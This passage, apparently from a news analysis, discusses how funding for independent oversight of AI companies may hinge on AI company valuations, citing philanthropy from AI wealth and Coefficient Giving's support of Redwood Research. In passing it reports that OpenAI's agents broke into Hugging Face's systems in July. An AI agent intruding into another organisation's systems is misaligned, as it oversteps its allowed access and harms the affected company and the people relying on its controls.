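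Private money may also be less steady than it looks. Berger expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Next Web points out that much of the budget for checking AI companies would then depend on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook shares, already pays for some of that checking by funding Redwood Research, one of the two organizations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. If AI shares fell sharply, a government could keep paying for such investigations, provided it still employed people who could do them.
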